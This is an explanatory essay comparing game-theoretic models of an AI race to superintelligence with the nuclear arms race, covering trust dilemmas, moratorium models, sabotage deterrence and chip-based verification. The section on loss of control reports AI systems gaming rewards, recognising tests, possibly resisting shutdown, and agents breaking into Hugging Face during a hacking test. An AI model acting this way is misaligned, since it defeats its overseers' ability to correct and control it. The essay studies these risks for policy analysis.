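In a game of chicken, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, so the advantage goes to whoever seems less likely to swerve. Schelling's man rocking the boat was playing chicken, and so, in part, were Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Fear of a crash makes a player more willing to swerve, but it also gives an opponent who knows about that fear more reason to stand firm.

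### A worked example

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or pause. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Winning is worth +1, losing is worth −1, and a mutual pause is worth 0. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by *D*. The risk of disaster is 10 per cent if one state races and 15 per cent if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
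|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −0.9 − 0.1*D* |
| Race | 0.9 − 0.1*D* | −0.15*D* |

A state that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing *D*. If both states race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, so its average payoff is zero.

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.9 − 0.1*D* > 0, which means *D* is below 9. If the rival races, racing is better when −0.15*D* > −0.9 − 0.1*D*, which means *D* is below 18.

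| Size of the disaster | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* below 9 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *D* from 9 to 18 | Pause | Race | Trust dilemma |
| *D* above 18 | Pause | Pause | Harmony: pausing is always best |

Two governments could therefore agree that a disaster would be eight times as bad as winning would be good, and both would still race. When *D* is between 9 and 18, each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If *D* is 12, a government should pause when it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pause too. That threshold rises to 80 per cent if *D* is 10 and falls to 20 per cent if *D* is 15.

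In this middle zone, rivals who both recognise the danger can still race if that recognition is not common knowledge. Suppose both governments put *D* at 12 but each believes the other puts it at 5. Each expects the other to race, so both race and end up with −1.8.

Fear of a rival's lead affects only the value of *D* at which a state would pause while its rival races. If the payoff from losing were −5 instead of −1, a state would still pause alongside a pausing rival once *D* passed 9, but it would not pause alone until *D* passed 56. If a second racer added much more danger, the game could also become chicken, where each state wants to race alone but stay out if its rival is racing. With a 30 per cent risk when both race and the original payoff from losing, this would happen for any *D* between 4.5 and 9.

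### If a second racer adds no danger

If the risk is instead 10 per cent whether one state races or both do, a state facing a racing rival gets −0.1*D* if it races and −0.9 − 0.1*D* if it pauses. The *D* terms cancel, so racing is better by 0.9 however large *D* is. The state faces the same chance of disaster either way, but racing gives it an even chance of winning.

The boundary stays at 9, so the states are in a trust dilemma whenever *D* is above 9. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same figure with a very similar model, and adds that if the risk is only 1 per cent, a disaster must be 99 times as bad as winning is good for the game to change. In a comment below the essay, its author notes that pausing can become the best choice for both sides if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

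The cancellation is complete only if the rival is certain to race. A state should pause if the chance that its rival will pause exceeds 9/*D*, which is 10 per cent when *D* is 90.

### The same sums for nuclear weapons

The nuclear disaster that governments feared would come from using weapons, not from storing them, so a government deciding whether to build the bomb had to ask whether having it would make an attack more or less likely.

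Suppose, again for illustration, that building weapons lowers a state's payoff by 0.3. If its rival is unarmed, there is no war, and the state loses 0.3 by building for no benefit. If its rival is armed, the chance of nuclear war is 5 per cent if the state is unarmed and 2 per cent if it is armed too. Its payoff against an armed rival is then −0.05*D* without weapons and −0.3 − 0.02*D* with them. Building is better once *D* exceeds 10, and its advantage grows with the harm a nuclear war would do.

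A larger *D* is a reason to build only if one believes that being unarmed invites attack. Sweden's opponents of the bomb believed the opposite, and on their view a larger *D* is a reason not to build.

The examples also differ in how confident a state must be of its rival's restraint before it should hold back itself.

| *D* | AI, risk of 10% or 15% | AI, risk of 10% either way | Nuclear weapons |
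|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 75% | 17% |
| 20 | None needed | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | None needed | 9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | None needed | 0.9% | 99% |

In the AI columns, a more frightened government needs less assurance that its rival is holding back before it does the same, because racing could itself cause the disaster. Greater fear raises the assurance needed in the nuclear column, because the disaster there is being defenceless against a hidden bomb. Brodie demanded near-perfect inspection for the same reason.

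The Manhattan Project did face one danger like those posed by AI. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. If he was right, the first test would have caused this disaster, whoever carried it out. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. Calculations showed that the danger was remote, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the test in 1945, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

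### Hostility, luck and information

Researchers have built more elaborate versions of these games. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early one, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, teams decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest team is certain to win. The researchers found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's progress. But the model assumes that a team's loss from a disaster can't exceed its gain from winning, which excludes cases where fear might stop a race altogether.

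Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the race. Each state in their model chooses a level of safety and gives up one unit of performance for each unit of safety. A parameter they call decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and a 99 per cent chance if it is 50. Races in the model are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is higher.

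Learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. Making capabilities public lowers the risk when luck plays a large part in who wins, because the calming effect is then stronger, but raises it when a small lead is enough to win. Secrecy has dangers too, as the missile gap of the late 1950s showed, when the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force.

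*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which states learn over time and can wait or deploy what they have in each period. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing falls in between, with a worse value the more hostile the rivals are. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the state that is behind is capable, it deploys despite the risk, and a race between equals is then safer than one with a clear leader.

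They also found that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the overall risk, because states may then deploy a powerful version they would otherwise have left alone. By contrast, whenever hostility affects the risk of disaster, it increases it. This fits the late 1980s, when the deepest nuclear cuts followed a decline in fear of the other side.

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager also modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In their model, such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered non-nuclear countries a similar bargain.

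### When fear favours a pause

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The paper assumes that exactly one country will succeed and that both have the same information and see the same risks. If the value of being first outweighs the perceived downsides of hurrying, both are likely to hurry. If the downsides are greater, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable but the countries may still race. In a related RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root likewise finds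 that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma on the racers' own assumptions. People who want the United States to race usually say that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful could also overwhelm its owner if it escaped control, and a rival who expected it might attack before the technology was ready. A government that puts survival first should prefer that nobody build it.

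They accept that such a government might still build. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the choice, even if some chance of cheating remained.

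This result depends heavily on their assumption that states seek security rather than supremacy. If winning in the worked example is worth 0 instead of +1, racing alone yields only −0.1*D*, so pausing is the best response to a paused rival for any *D* above 0. If winning is worth something in itself, the prisoner's dilemma returns when *D* is small.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification can be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race that states will accept some uncertainty. This holds in the AI examples above but not in the nuclear one. There, a larger *D* also makes mutual disarmament more attractive relative to both sides staying armed, yet a state needs more certainty before it disarms. The certainty a state needs depends mainly on how much it loses by trusting a rival that cheats, compared with what it loses by racing a rival that would have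 paused. The payoff gap between the two equilibria is a poor guide to it.

### Four outcomes for a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a pause on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state is less likely to win, but if it does, it wins safely.

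They find four possible outcomes.

- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause because the disaster would be so costly that racing is not worth it.
- **Preemption.** Both race because each fears the other's lead more than the disaster.
- **Trust.** Both would pause if each were confident of the other, but both race otherwise.
- **Subversion.** The frontrunner can afford to pause, and the laggard uses the pause to try to overtake it.

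Their formulas give the following boundaries for two equally capable states. The harm from a disaster is measured relative to a safe win, which counts as 1. Losing counts as 0 when the winner takes everything, so these figures can't be compared directly with *D* in the worked example.

| Conditions | Pausing is the best reply to a pause above | Pausing is the best reply to racing above |
|---|---|---|
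| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built makes pausing more attractive, because a racer gives up safety for a less certain gain. Preemption is more likely when rivals are equally capable, while a large gap in capability leads to Subversion instead. When the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty, a rival that is very far behind will race against a paused frontrunner unless the harm from disaster exceeds about 4.2.

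### Tan's suicide region

The economist David Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His model has two states on the verge of deploying AGI. A safe system is worth *V* to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, each state loses *D*.

deploying first = *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

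letting the rival deploy = −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term appears in both lines and cancels, as it did when a second racer added no danger. A state therefore deploys whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. If *I* is 10 and *π* is 80 per cent, the threshold is 12.5, however large *D* is.

However, a state is better off deploying than it would be if nobody deployed only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. With the same numbers, this threshold is 37.5 when *D* is 100 and 262.5 when *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the earlier threshold and this one the "suicide region", because a state there will deploy even though it expects to be worse off than if neither had. A bigger disaster widens the region, so states should regret more of their deployments, although it doesn't make them deploy any sooner in this version of the model.

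The result changes if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If a state gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's 70 per cent, it will deploy at a value of 6.25 when *D* is 50, and at any value when *D* is 100, just to stop the rival from deploying first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Both states can have this incentive at once, though they cannot both be right about whose system is safer.

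For the same reason, Tan expects little from warning disasters, which are accidents that cause serious harm but leave the rivals able to continue. Such an accident might convince both governments that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* does not affect when they deploy. If each trusts its own safety work more, it will deploy sooner. His one exception is a warning that leads governments to change the payoffs themselves.

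His formula suggests another, since governments may also learn from a warning that the technology is less likely to work safely. If *π* fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the threshold for deployment would double from 12.5 to 25. The states would wait longer because the prize had become less certain, even though their fear of disaster still cancelled out. The higher threshold would make little difference if they thought AGI was worth thousands.

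Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its rival also refrains, so *D* counts only against attacking, and a larger *D* makes attack less tempting. In AI, he writes in an article for the Lowy Institute, "mutually assured destruction is no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition." He is comparing the deployment of AI with the use of nuclear weapons. Building nuclear weapons is a different decision, which fear encouraged in the example above.

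Tan proposes two remedies. States could share the prize, and if they shared it equally, neither would gain by deploying first. Or a regulator could demand a deposit that a state would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. To align private and common interests, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, which Tan admits is impossible when *D* is the cost of global ruin. No regulator has the authority to demand such a deposit from the United States and China either. Tan thinks verification would calm the early stages of a race but could set off a final sprint if the state that was behind learned that its rival was about to succeed.

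### Why Tan and Roussel disagree

Both models concern rational states that fear the same disaster. The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what a state achieves by staying out.

Tan assumes that the rival is already racing, so a state in his model can deploy first or let its rival do so, but cannot choose a world in which neither deploys. He says this is why his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries decide before the race begins. Roussel and colleagues include the case in which the rival pauses, and in that case *D* never cancels.

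They also assume that joining a race adds to the danger. If two equally capable states face each other with little uncertainty, a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins, it does so safely. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of disaster from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent. When the disaster is bad enough, that reduction outweighs the better chance of winning that the state would get by racing. If the pausing state had no chance of winning, their model would give Tan's result, and racing would be the best reply to a racing rival however bad the disaster.

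A real moratorium might be closer to Tan's assumption on this point, because a country that has stopped development can hardly win. But it could lower the risk in another way, by giving the rival the confidence to take longer. In Tan's model, safety improves with time spent on research. If the chance of a safe system after *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.2*t*), for example, taking five years instead of two raises it from 33 to 63 per cent. Tan's cancellation leaves out this gain because it compares leading and following at the same moment, when the chance of a safe system is already fixed.

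His result is therefore most convincing for a government that believes its rival will deploy tomorrow. It is much less convincing for a government deciding years earlier whether to start a race, when the rival's plans may still depend on what that government does.

### What rational states leave out

These models treat each country as one person with one set of aims. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the choices of their companies, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also has to think about the next election. A country can race because an organisation within it gains from racing, as the US Air Force and the Soviet missile design bureaus did, even if the country as a whole would do better to pause.

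Individual leaders may also value the benefits differently. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see it as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. Winning would then be worth far more to that leader than to the state, and *D* would have to be higher before a pause became attractive.

People also do not always calculate as the models require. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but also a growing risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their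 opponent had chosen it or when they were behind. These events mattered more than players' attitudes to risk, and their first-round choices predicted their later ones.

These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and volunteers in a game may behave differently from governments. The risk in the game also fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides. But the results suggest that an early unsafe move can start a race between people who might otherwise have been careful, which is hard to see in a model where each side chooses only once.

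## How advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons

In the game models, whether rivals should pause depends on how dangerous the technology is to build, how much the winner gains, and how likely each side is to stop if the other does. Advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons in all three respects. Some of these differences give rivals more reason to hold back than the superpowers had, and others give them less.

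Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing to superintelligence would run three risks: a rival might overtake it, the race might lead to war, and humans might lose control of the technology altogether. American and Soviet leaders would have recognised the first two. The third is new, and it is the main reason to think that fear might affect an AI race differently from how it affected the nuclear arms race.

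### A danger that could strike the builder first

A stored warhead harms nobody unless someone fires it or there is an accident, and even a bad accident would leave most of the country that owned it unharmed. A government could therefore build thousands of warheads and reasonably hope never to suffer a nuclear explosion. A superintelligent system that escaped control would be dangerous regardless of who built it or what they meant to do with it.

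Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why control might fail. Developers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Good behaviour in training does not reveal why a system behaves well, and the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested. Nearly any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and no interruptions, so a system with the wrong goal might resist being switched off even if it had no hostility to people. The paper cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as evidence that systems already break rules to earn rewards. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

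A government that feared losing control of its own AI system would have a reason not to build it that no nuclear power ever had. But some researchers think they can learn to control more capable systems only by building and studying them, and they hope AI will eventually do much of the safety research. On this view, the danger is a reason to keep building, as it was for the bomb.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each system before a more capable one arrives. Competition would also draw people and computing power away from safety work. This argument is convincing against racing, but less so against building slowly, which would give researchers both the systems and the time to study them.

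### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The closest nuclear parallel to loss of control is Teller's suggestion in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is about four-fifths nitrogen, and a bomb might heat the air around it enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy released would then heat the air further out. If fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world.

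Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report of 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they chose the more dangerous assumption. They supposed that nitrogen nuclei would react almost every time they collided, and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a unit of energy that physicists also use for very high temperatures. On these assumptions, each nucleus in air at a temperature of *T* MeV would gain energy at this average rate:

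0.42 × √*T* MeV per millionth of a second

At 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees, the gain would be about 1.3 MeV per millionth of a second.

They compared this gain with the energy the air would lose. Hot electrons give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. Just above 10 MeV, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

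No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, which would take all the energy in roughly a million kilograms of fissile material. The first test bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which added to the margin of safety. Even so, the three physicists recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

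The physicists went ahead with the test in July 1945 mainly because earlier versions of this calculation had reassured them. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they knew ignition was impossible by the time Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth. They were also under pressure to hurry. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and a delay would have sent him into the talks without knowing whether he had a working bomb.

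The Germans had the same worry. Speer recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the earth he ruled might become a glowing star. However, Germany gave up its bomb for practical reasons, and the United States continued with its own once its physicists had done the calculations.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that it was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. He considers the 1946 report a fairly definitive refutation of the danger, based on well-established physics.

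Compton's remark suggests that people can be willing to stop, even during a war against Hitler, when the danger is to everyone, including themselves. That willingness was never tested, because the calculation indicated that it was safe to continue. AI developers have no comparable calculation to show whether a system more capable than its makers will do what they intend, and researchers disagree widely about the risk. A developer who wants to continue can therefore choose a reassuring estimate that developers who want to stop cannot prove wrong.

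Experts can also be wrong about things they can calculate. The designers of Castle Bravo later underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5, more than the narrowest margin in the ignition report. The ignition result was safer than this comparison suggests, because Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the reactions they knew about, while the Bravo designers overlooked an important one. But AI developers have neither that kind of margin nor well-understood physics to base their calculations on.

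Leaders might also accept a much higher risk than Compton would have. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. Even a 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

### What the winner would gain

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not dominate the world. During those years the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading western Europe.

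Some people expect superintelligence to bring a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. AI that could do any intellectual work could do research, including research on better AI. If each improvement made the next one faster, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, a small lead might grow until the leader had weapons that nobody else could resist.

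President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Vladimir Putin has predicted that the leading power in AI will eventually dominate the world, according to Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed an enemy's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. His argument appears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

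A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work together only 37 per cent of the time. Better AI could help planners add backups, but the other side could add decoys and move its weapons at random.

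A defence would have to stop every way of delivering a bomb, not only missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and says a government facing a perfect missile shield could hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's territory. That would be an alarming way to preserve deterrence, but the shield's owner would find it hard to feel safe.

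Fearon also doubts that economic growth from AI would translate into control over a nuclear rival. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He argues that a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. Each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so a country fighting for its survival can outbid a much richer one.

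Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object instead that very advanced AI might give its owner power over a country with today's systems, but not over one that was only a step behind. The leader would need a large gap to dominate, and rivals can keep it small by learning from the leader's published models, stealing its unpublished ones or sabotaging its data centres. The paper cites a five-level scale of computer security and puts AI companies at about level two or three. The top level would withstand the most determined attacks by a powerful state.

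An intelligence explosion might give one country a lead before its rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress would also make losing control of the AI more likely, and that no country would dominate if that happened. This is a good reason not to want an intelligence explosion, but a country that kept control might still gain from one.

Rendall and his co-authors think Fearon is too quick to set superintelligence aside because nobody can define it. They suggest that speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. But if nobody can say what superintelligence could do, nobody can be confident that a nuclear power would be safe from it or that it would bring victory.

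Fearon's case is strongest for AI that works through factories, sensors and weapons, because those would take time to build, giving rivals time to react. His case is weaker for a system that could manipulate a country's leaders, and he admits he does not know what anyone could do about such a system.

Doubts like these will reduce the pressure to race only if leaders share them. Stalin could fear an American lead without believing that the bomb would let the United States conquer the world. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller likewise argues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders believe about it. As long as they believe that the winner takes everything, this difference makes restraint harder than it was with nuclear weapons.

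A lead might still help with safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead partly so that it could use some of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and his colleagues object that China might attack first, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States. The missile race also counts against the plan, because American officials kept building missiles after they learned in 1961 that they were ahead.

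### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to deter states from seeking dominance through AI. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They might begin covertly, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

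Deterrence applied to advanced AI is meant to discourage governments from building the technology as well as from using it, an attraction that nuclear deterrence lacked.

But this also makes MAIM less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. A nuclear deterrent threatens a response to an attack that nobody could overlook, while MAIM threatens an attack on a project that has not yet hurt anyone. The nearest nuclear precedent is the preventive strike on the Soviet bomb programme that some American generals wanted in the 1940s, which the United States never attempted. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

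A state can sabotage a rival's AI project only if it can find it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the need for huge data centres, and that developers may learn to spread training across many sites. A government might also hide its most advanced work, leading a rival to strike the wrong building. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI but not stop it permanently.

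Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states be more transparent and use AI to help with inspections. That would make mistakes less likely, but it requires some of the cooperation that racing rivals would find hard to arrange.

Deterrence works better when each side knows what will provoke the other. Hendrycks and his colleagues mainly want to deter projects in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement. But AI already helps write AI software, so the change from assistance to self-improvement may be gradual, and two governments could easily disagree about when a project had gone too far.

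The threat of sabotage also depends on shared beliefs. A government that does not think its rival's AI is dangerous has no reason to sabotage it, and a government that does not expect sabotage will not be deterred. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the main parties "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work".

If companies secured themselves against hackers and saboteurs, a rival could stop them only with missiles. A missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and his co-authors respond that states should make the steps of escalation clear in advance and put data centres far from cities. They also argue that sabotage would be cheaper and less likely to fail than the alternatives, including a race.

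These measures would reduce casualties and confusion, but they might also make leaders more willing to consider a strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear rival's apparently harmless research, but they think a leader might take the risk if the rival were plainly going through an intelligence explosion, as Kennedy risked war over Cuba. If so, the threat of a strike would become more credible as the race went on, although stopping would be easiest early and both sides would be most frightened at the end.

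Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about MAIM because a race without it could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot tell which is more dangerous. Governments might automate nuclear decisions to save time, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for retaliatory strikes. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two countries might each enter a crisis believing it was stronger. MAIM could allow more time for safety research, but nobody has tested it, and it gives states a new reason to build powerful AI, since they may need it to watch and sabotage each other.

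### Civilian benefits and private builders

Hydrogen bombs have almost no civilian use. American and Soviet engineers tried using nuclear explosions to excavate land and extract oil and gas, but few of the projects were worth the radioactive fallout. A government that agreed to have fewer bombs therefore gave up some military strength and saved money. Nuclear power was valuable, but negotiators could treat reactors separately, as they did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

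As a general-purpose technology, AI is closer to electricity than to nuclear weapons. The same model can help a doctor, a programmer and a weapons designer. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, adds that once a company has trained a model, each further use costs very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safe AGI might cure diseases and greatly speed up economic growth, and that people would be better off having those benefits sooner. Voters and companies would feel the loss if governments held AI back, whereas hardly anyone outside the weapons laboratories felt a loss when a warhead was cancelled.

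How much countries would lose by limiting AI depends on what their governments agree to give up. A ban on superintelligence would leave existing AI in use, and hospitals could keep finding new applications for it. AI's benefits are also easier to share than military power. A medicine discovered with American AI would work in China, so each country gains something from the other's progress, whereas neither superpower gained from the other's nuclear weapons. Both differences reduce the pressure to race but do not remove it, because companies may not know in advance which improvements will lead to superintelligence.

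Companies lead the development of advanced AI, whereas during the Cold War the American military often led innovation and civilian industry adapted the results. Eoin McNamara notes that the military now relies much more on civilian technology, so a government that regulated AI strictly might worry about weakening its own forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's warning that firms competing for first place may give too little weight to national interests.

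The number of developers is a further problem. Rendall and his co-authors cite a survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries in 2020, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With many developers, the least cautious one can decide what happens to everyone, which researchers call the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 40 per cent. Few of those 72 projects could have afforded to build the most advanced systems, so the number of developers able to do so today is probably much smaller.

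Private ownership also makes restraint easier in some ways. A government can order a company to stop and punish it for refusing, while no higher authority could do that to the governments that built the bomb. Companies might also accept common rules for commercial reasons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms, whose members would gain access to valuable markets by meeting shared standards.

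On balance, private development probably makes AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. The US Air Force and the Soviet missile bureaus had to persuade their governments to pay for weapons, but AI companies can raise money from investors and customers, so they can keep building unless a government wants to restrain them.

### What inspectors could check

Cold War agreements worked best when each side could observe what it wanted to limit. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, a measurement that experts on both sides could check.

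Some argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons because no instrument can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Some researchers try to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods cannot yet provide proof that other experts would generally accept.

An agreement could limit the inputs developers need to build AI instead of relying on measurements of how dangerous the finished system is. Some of these inputs are much easier to observe than others.

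| What inspectors would look for | What reveals it | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Large production plants and radiation | A few kilograms are enough for a bomb |
| Missile silos | Satellite photographs | Photographs do not show how many warheads a missile carries |
| AI chips | Few factories make the most advanced ones, and many are in Taiwan | Chips are small, and military and civilian projects use the same ones |
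| Data centres | Large buildings that use a great deal of electricity | The outside does not show what the chips are computing |
| Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | Very little | Anyone with access can copy the file |
| Algorithms | Publications and recruitment may give hints | A few researchers can keep an idea secret |

Inspecting chips and data centres looks like a promising way to verify AI agreements. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviewed three types of nuclear agreement for lessons about AI that needs thousands of specialised chips. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying agreements on such AI would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. They should also set up an incomplete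 system early, so that they could quickly fill the gaps once they had the political will.

Baker's conclusion depends on AI continuing to need so many chips. If, for example, better algorithms halved the number required every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 3,100 in five years and about 100 in ten. Inspectors could find 100,000 chips in a few huge buildings, but 100 might fit in an ordinary office. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has never fallen like this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the most advanced AI may continue to need large, visible data centres, but that smaller ones will eventually be enough to build systems more advanced than today's. An agreement based on counting chips might therefore have to become stricter every year.

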